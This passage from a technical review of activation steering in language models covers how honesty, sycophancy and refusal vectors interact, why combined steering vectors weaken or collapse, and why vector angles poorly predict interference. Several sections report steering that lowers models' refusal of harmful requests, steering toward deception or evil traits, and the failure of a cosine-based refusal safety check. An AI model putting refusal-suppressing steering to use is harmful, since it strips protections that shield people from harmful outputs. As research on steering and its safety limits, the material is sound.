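Vennemeyer and colleagues could separate sycophantic from genuine agreement, while another group found that suppressing yielding also suppresses updating. These findings are compatible because the two groups studied different behaviors. Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiments used questions that the model could already answer, so it could agree with a correct user without changing its answer, whereas updating starts from a wrong answer. A steered model could therefore agree with users who confirm what it already knows and still fail to correct its wrong answers when other users point them out.

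The accuracies and abandonment rates reported by Genadi and colleagues imply how often a model switched from a wrong answer to a correct one after the user expressed doubt. Steering against sycophancy raised this from about 12% to 18% of all questions in Gemma-3-4B and lowered it from 12% to 11% in Llama-3.2-3B. The steering evidently didn't make either model stick to its first answer regardless of whether it was right. However, the user gave no evidence, so a corrected answer was closer to a second guess than to an update.

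An anti-sycophancy vector should reduce false agreement without stopping the model from affirming true statements, correcting itself when given good evidence, or answering accurately when no user has expressed a view.

Making an assistant friendlier may undo some of this work. Ma, Zou and colleagues cite a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy*. That paper is about training, and steering may have different effects. The warmth vector in Llama 2 7B barely changed the sycophancy score, but the score was already close to its ceiling.

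### The table so far

The table below collects the best available measurements. The rows show what researchers steered, and a dash means no clear measurement seems to exist.

| Steered behavior | Effect on honesty | Effect on refusal | Effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, raised | Honesty: up from 53.6% to 81.2%, Llama-3.3-70B (Herbster and colleagues). Truthfulness: up, Gemma-3-4B (Genadi and colleagues). Unsupported claims: accuracy up roughly 50%, Llama-3.1-8B (Siu and colleagues) | Honesty: —. Truthfulness: —. Less hallucination: down in one setup, size not summarized, Llama-3.1-8B (Siu and colleagues) | Honesty: —. Truthfulness: about zero, Gemma-3-4B (Genadi and colleagues). Less hallucination: measured, no overall sign, three models (Siu and colleagues) |
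| Refusal, lowered | Honesty: —. Truthfulness and hallucination: substantial change, no overall sign, three models (Siu and colleagues) | Down, effectiveness above 50%, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B (Siu and colleagues) | Up, no overall size for sycophancy alone, three models (Siu and colleagues) |
| Sycophancy, lowered | Honesty: —. Truthfulness: +2.4 points, Gemma-3-4B, and −0.6, Llama-3.2-3B (Genadi and colleagues). Agreement with true statements: down 14%, Llama-3-8B (Buchan). Hallucination: — | — | Abandoned answers: down from 51.7% to 25.0%, Llama-3.2-3B (Genadi and colleagues). Agreement with both sides: down 89%, Llama-3-8B (Buchan) |

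These entries come from different models, vectors and scores, so they do not form a gain matrix. Ong and colleagues come closest to the right design, since they scored all 67 behaviors on the same model for every vector that worked, but they steered one behavior at a time.

Siu and colleagues measured how steering hallucination affects refusal and how steering refusal affects hallucination in the same models, but they don't give the sizes of these effects in their summary. In Gemma-3-4B, steering truthfulness had little effect on answer-switching, and steering answer-switching had little effect on truthfulness. This would put the relative gain near 1, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate coupling.

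The empty cell for refusal matters most to the operator. If the effect of lowering refusal also holds in reverse, raising refusal would reduce sycophancy. If steering against sycophancy then also raises refusal, the operator would get both improvements with less steering but would find it harder to set them separately. If it lowers refusal, the pair would be a reversal, and each correction would overshoot. Tang and colleagues found that adding sycophancy vectors during fine-tuning changed refusal, so steering against sycophancy may well change it too.

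Four runs on one model would fill the table's nine entries: one without steering and one with each vector alone. Four more runs, one with each pair of vectors and one with all three, would show whether the effects add up. The prompts would need to include instructions to lie, harmful requests with and without adversarial wording, and user challenges with and without evidence.

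## What happens when several steering vectors are added together?

Adding several steering vectors together usually makes each behavior weaker than steering it alone, and often makes the text worse. Some combinations work well, though, and researchers disagree about how reliable plain addition is. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which behaviors they combined, how strongly they steered, and what they compared the results with.

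### Merging five vectors into one

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) reported an early test in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat for five behaviors: myopia (a preference for immediate rewards), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They scored each behavior by the share of two-choice questions on which the model picked the matching answer.

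They first merged all five vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, summing or averaging the vectors, with or without the strength that had worked best for each one alone, and adding or subtracting the result. They call the results "largely unsuccessful". Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking hardly moved, and opposition to immigration generally moved the wrong way.

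Some of this failure came from averaging. An average of five vectors contains each one at a fifth of its strength, so four of the eight versions had little chance of working. Only the two weighted sums gave every vector the strength that had worked alone, and their results were inconsistent. Adding the weighted sum raised myopia more than the myopia vector did alone, but subtracting the corresponding sum also raised it. In the subtracted version, the sycophancy vector had the largest weight, though it had almost no effect on sycophancy even when used alone.

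Van der Weij and colleagues then added the five vectors at five neighboring layers, 11 to 15, all with the same strength. Myopia and wealth-seeking now moved about as far as they had under individual steering. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration moved less and did so less steadily, and at small strengths agreeableness moved in the wrong direction. At a strength of 1, the model's general ability to predict text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

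They concluded that adding the vectors at separate layers is more promising than merging them into one. But the comparison was biased toward separate layers, because they tried 81 strengths there and only one setting for each merged vector. It is also unclear why using neighboring layers should help so much, since the residual stream carries every addition forward. By layer 15 it contains all five vectors anyway, along with any changes the layers in between made in response. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites this result in favor of separate vectors but warns that adding vectors at several layers can also compound the disruption.

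### Two to four writing styles

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared several ways of combining vectors on the same models. They built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, emojis and a formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each vector alone, they searched for the layer (16 or 20) and strength that brought out the style most strongly while keeping average coherence at or above 75 out of 100.

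They then steered two styles at once. The table gives a judge model's average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. With one vector at a time, the average expression rating was about 76 for Qwen and 72 for Llama.

| Method for two vectors | Qwen: expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing the overlap | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
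| Average of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of expression, and the three that used the individually tuned strengths also damaged the text. This damage is unsurprising because each strength was tuned to give the most expression within the coherence limit, which left little room for a second vector.

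The unit-vector averages kept the text coherent, probably because they steer the model less strongly. Subbiah and colleagues set the common strength to twice the length of a typical vector at that layer. When two vectors are averaged, each is therefore applied at about its natural length, a strength of roughly 1. For single vectors, the search covered strengths from 1 to 5. Some of the lost expression may therefore come from weaker steering rather than conflict between the styles.

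The table shows no clear benefit from using separate layers. Compared with the sum, separate layers gave slightly more expression on Qwen and slightly less on Llama, and both differences are about one standard error. The test is limited because the methods differ only for pairs whose two vectors have the same best layer, and for those pairs "separate layers" meant moving one vector by a single layer.

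With three or four vectors, on summaries and emails, expression of the behaviors fell further. With four, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. But the coherence of the unit-vector averages rose as more vectors were added. This is unsurprising, since averaging k vectors gives each one 1/k of the common strength, so with four vectors each gets half as much as with two.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength shared by all the vectors as more are added. They acknowledge that they could not fully tune four strengths together, so four carefully tuned vectors might do better than the simple combination rules they tested.

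### Language, brevity and refusal

Kang and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. They used one vector to make the model answer in another language, one to shorten its answers and one to make it refuse less often. They tested four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters with nine target languages, and added each vector at a layer where it had worked well alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14.

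They compared steering with prompting, which adds a sentence to the prompt asking for the same things. The overall score was the harmonic mean of success on each goal and the relevance of the answer, so failing at one goal pulls the whole score down.

| Combination | Steering compared with prompting |
|---|---|
| Language and reduced refusal | Better on average in all four models, most clearly in Llama-3.1-70B |
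| Language and conciseness | Generally worse, and more variable across languages |
| All three | Better in all four models, but the most variable |

The two combinations that beat prompting both include reduced refusal. Models often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt asks them not to, so prompting scores low on that behavior, and a single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If prompting scores 0.9 on language, 0.9 on relevance and 0.1 on reduced refusal, its harmonic mean is about 0.25, while a steered model that scores 0.6 on all three has a harmonic mean of 0.6. Models are usually good at following a request to be brief, so steering has less to gain there.

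Kang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the weaker pair. They note that the language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly at later layers, and conjecture that vectors combine best when they are at right angles.

The way conciseness is scored complicates both explanations. The score is the percentage by which an answer is shorter than a reference answer, counted in tokens. Some languages need more tokens to express the same content, so a change of language can alter the score by itself, which could account for some of the variation between languages. For the three-way combination, the reference lengths for all four models came from Llama-3.1-8B, so a model that naturally writes shorter answers than Llama scores higher even without steering.

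The standard for text quality was also modest. One published success is a German answer about vaccines that contains the basic grammatical error "Kein Infektion".

The three-way result is still good evidence that a sum at one layer can work. In all four models, the refusal and conciseness vectors shared a layer, so the program added them there. These vectors are nearly at right angles, which makes their combined length about 8.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.3 in Llama-3.1-70B, and 100 and 113 in the two Qwen models. The largest strengths in the single-vector tests were 8 for Llama and 80 for Qwen. The sum was therefore stronger than any single vector tested, and steering still did better than prompting.

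### Why a plain sum can fail

The simplest problem is that the vectors differ in length. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest trait vector had 2.8 times the length of the shortest. The ratio was smaller deeper in the model, at 1.4 in layer 14 and 1.6 in layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth. If a vector of length 2.8 is added to one of length 1 at a right angle, their sum lies about 20 degrees from the longer vector and 70 degrees from the shorter. If an engineer then shrinks the sum to length 1 to protect the quality of the text, the shorter vector keeps only a third of its original strength.

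Scaling every vector to length one fixes this but leaves the angles. Ghasemi and colleagues measured these for five conversational tones at layer 14 of the same model. The cosines ranged from −0.45, for "concise" and "expert", to 0.46, for "casual" and "empathetic". (A cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposites.)

Suppose an engineer adds the concise and expert vectors, each at strength 1. The concise vector moves the activation 1 unit along the concise direction, but the expert vector moves it back 0.45 units, so the two partly cancel and the net push is 0.55. The casual and empathetic vectors overlap, so adding both gives a net push of 1.46 along each direction. The overlap can be much larger. Ogasawara and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between their vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for seeking power, so adding both pushes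 the activation almost twice as far along each direction as the engineer intended.

The total push also grows with the number of vectors. For k vectors of length one, the squared length of the sum is the sum of all their dot products. Each vector's product with itself is 1, which contributes k. The other k(k − 1) products are cosines, and if their average is ρ, they contribute k(k − 1)ρ. The length of the sum is therefore

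√(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

Five steering vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other have a sum of length √5, or about 2.24. If the average cosine between pairs is 0.5, the sum has length √15, or about 3.87. The sum's average component along each vector's own direction is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of vectors and ρ is the average cosine. This is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

This matters if the text stays coherent only up to some total length. Suppose that limit is 1, just enough for one vector at full strength. The engineer then has to divide every strength by the length of the sum, which leaves an average push along each direction of

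√((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

With two vectors at right angles, each behavior would get 0.71 of its usual push, and with five it would get 0.45, even if the vectors had no effect on one another's behaviors. If the five vectors have an average cosine of 0.5, each behavior gets 0.77 of its usual push, but most of that push is in a direction that all five vectors share, so the engineer gets more strength but less separate control.

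Total length is only a rough guide to damage, as the long sums in Kang and colleagues' experiment suggest. Still, the limit can be severe. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B toward pairs of traits, they varied the strength of the plain sum:

| Strength, relative to the reference setting | Average trait score (0 to 10) | Coherence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 |
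| 1 | 2.02 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 6.0 |

The text broke down before the traits changed noticeably. These pairs were drawn from five traits, including deception and evil, which safety training suppresses, so steering might have worked better with milder traits.

In another study, plain addition worked poorly even when the researchers retuned the strength for each combination. Across three models and two sets of behaviors, a single vector improved its target in 93% to 100% of cases. With two vectors, only 29% to 58% of the targeted behaviors improved, and with three, 28% to 58%. The study used plain addition as a baseline for a new method that rotates activations, so the researchers had less reason to optimize it beyond tuning its strength.

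### Some pairs combine well and others collapse

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both traits' vectors at layer 20, at the highest strength they tested, and compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone.

In 64 pairs, both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither lost more than 20 points. In 67, one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both lost more than 20 points, and their combined score averaged only 56 out of 200. These 40 included evil with sarcastic and evil with sycophantic.

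The outcome depended heavily on how the model behaved without steering. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds little, and "steerable" if it scores lower without steering and steering clearly raises the score.

| Pair | Both hold up | One weakens | Both weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
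| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

A model shows a natural trait such as conscientiousness without steering, so the trait can persist even if a second vector disrupts the effect of the first. In the pairs of one natural and one steerable trait that went wrong, the natural trait stayed strong while the steerable one weakened. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests by default, so if refusal follows this pattern, adding a refusal vector to others would probably leave refusal intact and might weaken the other behaviors. Zeng and colleagues did not test refusal, and they studied pairs in only one model.

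This pattern may also explain some favorable results. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted vectors for the Big Five personality traits at a single layer, then had a judge rate the model's responses to scenarios based on a personality questionnaire. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Adding the outgoing vector while subtracting the compassionate one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

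Compassion, however, already scored 90.8 out of 100 without steering, so the successful sum paired a steerable trait with what Zeng and colleagues would call a natural one. Feng and colleagues subtracted the "solitary" vector from the "outgoing" vector and got more extraversion than from the "outgoing" vector alone. But those two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so subtracting one is much like adding more of the other, and the result is only weak evidence about combining different behaviors.

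### Why the studies disagree

The studies also used different standards of success:

| Study | Compared the combination with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Weij and colleagues | Each vector alone | Merging mostly failed; separate layers worked for two of five behaviors |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Each vector alone | Every method lost expression |
| Zeng and colleagues | Each vector's best result alone | Both traits held up in 37% of pairs |
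| Ghasemi and colleagues | No steering | With two or three vectors, 28% to 58% of targets improved |
| Kang and colleagues | Prompting | Two of three combinations did better |
| Feng and colleagues | No steering | Selected combinations moved scores in the expected directions |

The same data could pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a trait's score rises from 20 to 80 with its own vector alone, but only to 50 when several vectors are combined. The trait has still moved in the expected direction, but it has lost half its gain.

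The choice of behaviors is probably the most important difference between these studies. Zeng and colleagues kept the model, layer, strength and judge the same, yet some pairs combined well and others collapsed. A study of only two or three combinations could easily have found either result. Kang and colleagues' favorable results include the output language, which differs from most behaviors in these studies because a model can write in German and still be brief or blunt. A rhyming screenplay and a formal email, by contrast, require conflicting choices in every sentence.

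Subbiah and colleagues found a trade-off in steering strength. Adding the vectors at their full individual strengths damaged the text, while smaller strengths weakened the styles. Zeng and colleagues used the highest strength for both vectors and report no coherence scores for the pairs, so some of the 40 collapses may be broken text.

The choice of layer matters, but putting the vectors at different layers may not be what helps. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward humor and sycophancy with a plain sum, the average score ranged from 0.7 to 6.1 depending on the layer. The peak was at layer 16, where coherence fell to 50 and much of the output was gibberish. The angles between vectors also change with depth, so moving to another layer can replace one conflict with another. When Kang and colleagues used different layers, they placed the vectors 8 to 20 layers apart, much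 farther than in the other two studies that tried separate layers. Testing whether distance helps would require moving one vector while holding constant the effect it has when used alone, and none of these studies did that.

### Which results isolate an interaction?

If a trait's score drops when a second vector is added, the two vectors may be interacting, or the second vector may lower the trait on its own (a cross-effect). Telling these apart requires all four runs of the two-by-two experiment (neither vector, each one alone, and both together), with the same layers, strengths and prompts.

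Only one study here, by Ogasawara and colleagues, reports all four scores, for sycophancy and warmth in one model. The interactions calculated earlier were about −1 point on warmth and 6 points on sycophancy, small enough to be noise.

The other studies each have a limitation. Van der Weij and colleagues tested each vector alone at layer 15 but spread the vectors over layers 11 to 15 when combining them. Subbiah and colleagues did not report how one style's vector changes another style's score. Kang and colleagues did not score answer length when only the language vector was on, and they capped those answers at 64 tokens, compared with 512 in the runs that tested conciseness.

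Ghasemi and colleagues' single-tone and joint scores are not directly comparable. They tested every combination of five tones, so each tone counts equally in the averages for one, two and three vectors, and the unsteered average should stay the same. But in Llama-3.2-3B, it rises from 3.80 for single tones to 5.06 for pairs and 5.22 for triples. The judge may rate a tone differently when it rates several at once. Subtracting a single-tone score from a joint score would mix this shift with any real interaction.

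The pairs tested by Zeng and colleagues allow a partial answer even without the missing scores. A trait's score can't fall below zero, so the cross-effect of a second vector alone can lower it by at most the unsteered score. If a trait scores 5 without steering, 80 with its own vector and 30 in a pair, at most 5 of the 50 lost points can be a cross-effect, so the interaction must be −45 or lower. Similarly, every destructive pair containing a trait with an unsteered score below 20 has a negative interaction on that trait, provided the single and joint scores come from the same layer. Many steerable traits in Qwen3-8B have low unsteered scores, so real interactions are probably common among the 40 destructive pairs, though broken text could be causing some of them.

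Scoring each of the 19 vectors on the other 18 traits would take 342 more measurements and give the interaction for all 171 pairs.

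## Does the angle between two vectors predict their interference?

The angle between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of whether they will interfere. A vector's effect on a behavior depends on how the rest of the model uses that vector, which the angle doesn't measure. Forecasts that account for this are somewhat better but still far from accurate. A reliable angle-based forecast would save a lot of work, because an angle takes a moment to compute, while measuring the cross-effects among a few dozen behaviors can take more than 100,000 answers.

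### The case for right angles

Many researchers assume that vectors at right angles do not interfere. Feng and colleagues, for example, say that adding and subtracting their trait vectors works partly because the vectors are approximately orthogonal. The intuition is that adding a vector to an activation does not change the activation's component along any vector at right angles to it. The assumption also fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial share of papers adopt that hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools such as steering vectors.

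The best evidence for the assumption comes from Kang and colleagues, whose nearly orthogonal vectors for language and reduced refusal combined more reliably than their slightly overlapping vectors for language and conciseness. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal-reducing vector to language steering worsened the overall score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal-reducing vector at late layers. Kang and colleagues call this preliminary support for a conjecture and acknowledge that the relationship is imperfect.

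This result is weak support. The researchers studied only three attributes, and all the cosines were close to zero, so there was little variation to learn from. The overlap between German and Russian also appeared at late layers, but the researchers added the two vectors at layers 12 and 28 of a 64-layer model, so it was not the overlap between the vectors they used.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of research on how models arrange concepts, points out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal, with a cosine close to zero. The typical cosine between two random vectors of n numbers is about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. A small cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps two behaviors separate.

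### Why a right angle is not enough

Suppose that the score for behavior j changes smoothly with the activation h. The score's gradient, written ∇yⱼ, is the vector that points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a small steering strength α,

yⱼ(h + αvᵢ) ≈ yⱼ(h) + α(vᵢ · ∇yⱼ)

so the gain from vector i to score j is the dot product vᵢ · ∇yⱼ. The vector for behavior j does not appear in this formula. The angle that matters is the one between vᵢ and the gradient of score j, and that gradient need not point along vⱼ. A difference-of-means vector records how activations differ between two sets of examples, while the gradient depends on what the later layers do with an activation. To steer behavior j successfully, vⱼ only needs a large enough dot product with the gradient.

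Two steering vectors can interfere substantially even when they are orthogonal. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), and the gradient of score 2 is (0.6, 0.8). Steering along v₂ raises score 2 by 0.8 per unit of strength, as intended, but steering along v₁ also raises it by 0.6 per unit.

The effect of v₂ on score 1 depends on the gradient of score 1. If that gradient is (1, 0), v₂ does not affect score 1 and the coupling is one-way. If it is (0.9, −0.4), v₂ lowers score 1 by 0.4 per unit while v₁ still raises score 2, so the effect reverses sign between the two directions. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is zero in both cases.

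Vectors can also overlap without changing each other's scores. If v₁ were (0.8, −0.6), its cosine with v₂ would be −0.6, but its effect on score 2 would be 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

The angle is also partly arbitrary, because many different vectors can steer a behavior equally well. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, the steering vector for a behavior cannot be uniquely determined from a model's inputs and outputs. In its experiments, perturbations at right angles to a vector worked almost as well as the vector itself. If we add a third dimension that neither score depends on, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have the same effects as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but their cosine is 0.5 instead of 0. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so vectors with the same effects can differ in many more ways.

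Two vectors at right angles can also interact when added at the same layer, separately from any cross-effects. Their interaction is v₁ᵀMv₂, as given earlier, where M is the matrix of second derivatives. With M = [0, −1; −1, 0] and the original v₁ and v₂, the interaction is −1.

### Right angles at one layer and at the next

The guarantee that a right angle provides holds only at the layer where the engineer intervenes. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested what happens afterwards. They searched for a second direction that controls refusal and is exactly orthogonal to the usual difference-of-means direction. They then ablated one direction and tracked how strongly the other was present in the activations at the last token of each of 128 harmful instructions.

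In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction left the other unchanged in the first layer but weakened it in the nonlinear layers that followed.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

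where x is the activation at that layer. In words, ablating either direction must not change how closely the activations align with the other. By adding a penalty for violations to their search, they found pairs of directions that came close to meeting this condition, so it is not impossibly strict.

Representational independence doesn't guarantee that an operator can steer two behaviors without interference, because it concerns the model's activations and not its behavior scores. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found all control refusal, so two representationally independent directions can still change the same score. The condition is also defined in terms of ablation, and adding a vector may have different effects.

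### Testing the angle against measured cross-effects

Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the cross-effects in their matrix from the cosine between the two vectors. They left out one behavior at a time and predicted its cross-effects from the rest. The cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several refined versions reached 23%. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable because the angle cannot predict a reversal.

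They also tested a common safety check, which treats a vector as safe if its cosine with the refusal vector is low. For this check to work, vectors that point more toward refusal should increase refusal more. But the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal vector and its effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11). With about 50 vectors per model, these estimates are too uncertain to prove that the correlation is exactly zero, but the upper ends of their 95% intervals were only 0.06 to 0.19. Operators therefore can't rely on this check to tell them whether an honesty vector, for example, will weaken refusal.

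The angle was an even worse predictor when the vectors came from different layers. In a smaller test on Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues took each behavior's vector from its own layer, and the cosine explained none of the variance. This is further reason to doubt that angles can explain results like those of Kang and colleagues, who placed their language vector many layers before the others.

Vectors can also produce similar behavior without being similar. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reaches its answers. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, yet steering had no effect on behavior. In another model, a vector built from one dataset was not aligned with any of the others but still worked on questions from a second dataset.

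### Forcing vectors to right angles

A more direct test is to make the vectors orthogonal and see whether the cross-effects disappear. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) did this for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B toward and away from one trait at a time. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits, and a vector's effect on a trait was the difference between that trait's ratings in the two steering directions.

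Their strictest method turns all five vectors just enough to put them at right angles, so that no two have a cosine above 0.00000001. The table averages their results over the five vectors, ignoring signs.

| Model and vectors | Effect on the steered trait | Largest effect on another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B, original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
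| Ministral-8B, orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Orthogonal vectors still changed some other trait about as much as the one they targeted. The average over all 20 cross-effects in Llama was also nearly the same with exactly orthogonal vectors (2.2 points) as with a milder method that left cosines as high as 0.53 (2.3 points).

The gradient argument suggests why so little changed. In Llama, the orthogonal vectors kept 83% to 94% of the original trait signal, so they had turned only slightly, and their dot products with the gradients of the five scores would also change only slightly.

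Some of the remaining coupling may come from the measurement rather than the model. Steering toward agreeableness raised openness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues attribute such patterns to correlations that the models learned from their training data, but a judge that gives a pleasant answer high marks on every desirable trait would produce the same pattern. The steering was also strong enough to move many ratings by 3 points out of a possible 4, so scores near the ends of the scale could hide a moderate reduction in coupling. Text generated with the orthogonal vectors was also less fluent than Bhandari and colleagues had reported for the original vectors in earlier work.

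When they removed the overlaps one vector at a time, the conscientiousness vector in Llama ended up lowering conscientiousness by 3 points. The software probably caused this, since standard routines for this calculation often flip a vector's sign. They attribute the result to the order in which they processed the vectors, but subtracting an overlap can't reverse a vector's component along its original direction, only shrink it.

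*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also found, across three sets of traits and three model families, that removing the overlap between vectors barely changed behavior. It reported that Big Five vectors were nearly orthogonal to begin with, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found substantial overlap. The angles between vectors evidently depend on how researchers build them, even when the vectors have the same names.

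### The causal inner product

The trouble may be how researchers measure angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that ordinary angles at a model's last layer have no fixed meaning. The model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the final activation and a vector for that word. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse of Aᵀ changes the angles but leaves the dot products, and therefore the predictions, the same. With A = [1, 1; 0, 1], the word-side directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart instead of 90. Training depends only on the predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of angles over the other.

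Park and colleagues propose choosing the angles by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. A word's language and its gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because a word can't do both. A causal inner product is a way of computing dot products that puts every pair of separable concepts at right angles. Under some assumptions, one such product is

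⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

In this theory, each concept has two directions, one for reading it and one for changing it. To change gender without changing language, a direction must be at right angles to the direction that reads language, not to the one that changes it. This is the gradient argument again, since at the last layer the gradient of the log-odds between "queen" and "king" is exactly the difference between their word vectors. In experiments with Llama 2 7B, adding the gender-changing direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

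Applying this to honesty or sycophancy is much harder. Park and colleagues cover only the last layer and concepts that a single word can express, while engineers usually steer at middle layers and toward behaviors that only become apparent over a whole answer. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also found that whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal. In its tests, "joy" words were nearly at right angles to sadness, though one would expect opposites to have negative cosines. Categories made of random words, and even random word vectors from an untrained model, gave similar results. Right angles after whitening therefore don't prove that a model treats two concepts separately.

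Ong and colleagues tried a related kind of whitening at the layer where they steered, using the covariance of unsteered activations instead of that of word vectors. They also tried removing the one direction their steering vectors had most in common. The table gives the share of variance in cross-effects that each version explained.

| Version of the cosine | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
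|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Whitened | 21% | 23% | 17% |
| Plain, shared direction removed | 6% | 23% | 3% |

Whitening helped on both Gemma models but not on Qwen. A small example suggests one reason. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 because both point mostly along the first axis. If activations vary three times as much along that axis as along the second, whitening turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. This helps if the first axis has little to do with the behavior scores, but it hurts if that axis is what makes both vectors affect the same scores, because the cosine no longer shows their overlap.

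The last row of the table fits this explanation for two of the models. Removing the shared direction greatly improved the prediction on Gemma-3-12B, where that direction seems to have hidden the useful differences, and ruined it on Qwen, where that direction seems to have carried most of the signal. On Gemma-3-4B, whitening helped but removing the shared direction did not, so there must be another cause. An engineer can't tell which version to use without first measuring the cross-effects that the angle was supposed to predict.

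### Carrying the vector forward

The gradient argument suggests a better approach, which is to estimate the gradients. For a score such as the gap between two logits, software can compute the gradient directly. This is much harder for a judge's rating of a long answer, so Ong and colleagues estimate its equivalent from ordinary, unsteered text:

1. Generate between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers, have the judge score them, and record the activations at the layer where steering will happen and at another layer four or five layers later.

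2. For each behavior j, fit a linear probe rⱼ, a set of weights that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.

3. Fit one matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.

4. Predict the effect of vector i on behavior j as (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ.

The matrix W maps the steering vector vᵢ to a later layer, where the dot product of the result with the probe rⱼ gives the predicted effect on score j. This prediction equals vᵢ · (Wᵀrⱼ), so Wᵀrⱼ takes the place of the gradient. In the two-dimensional example, let W = [1, 0; 0.6, 0.8] and r₂ = (0, 1). The vector v₁ = (1, 0) is at right angles to r₂, but W maps it to (1, 0.6), so the predicted effect on score 2 is 0.6. Because vectors and probes play different roles, the predicted effect of vᵢ on score j can differ from that of vⱼ on score i, as the measured effects do.

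The next table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured cross-effects. The first number in each cell is for a steering vector new to the method, and the second is for a new behavior.

| Predictor | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
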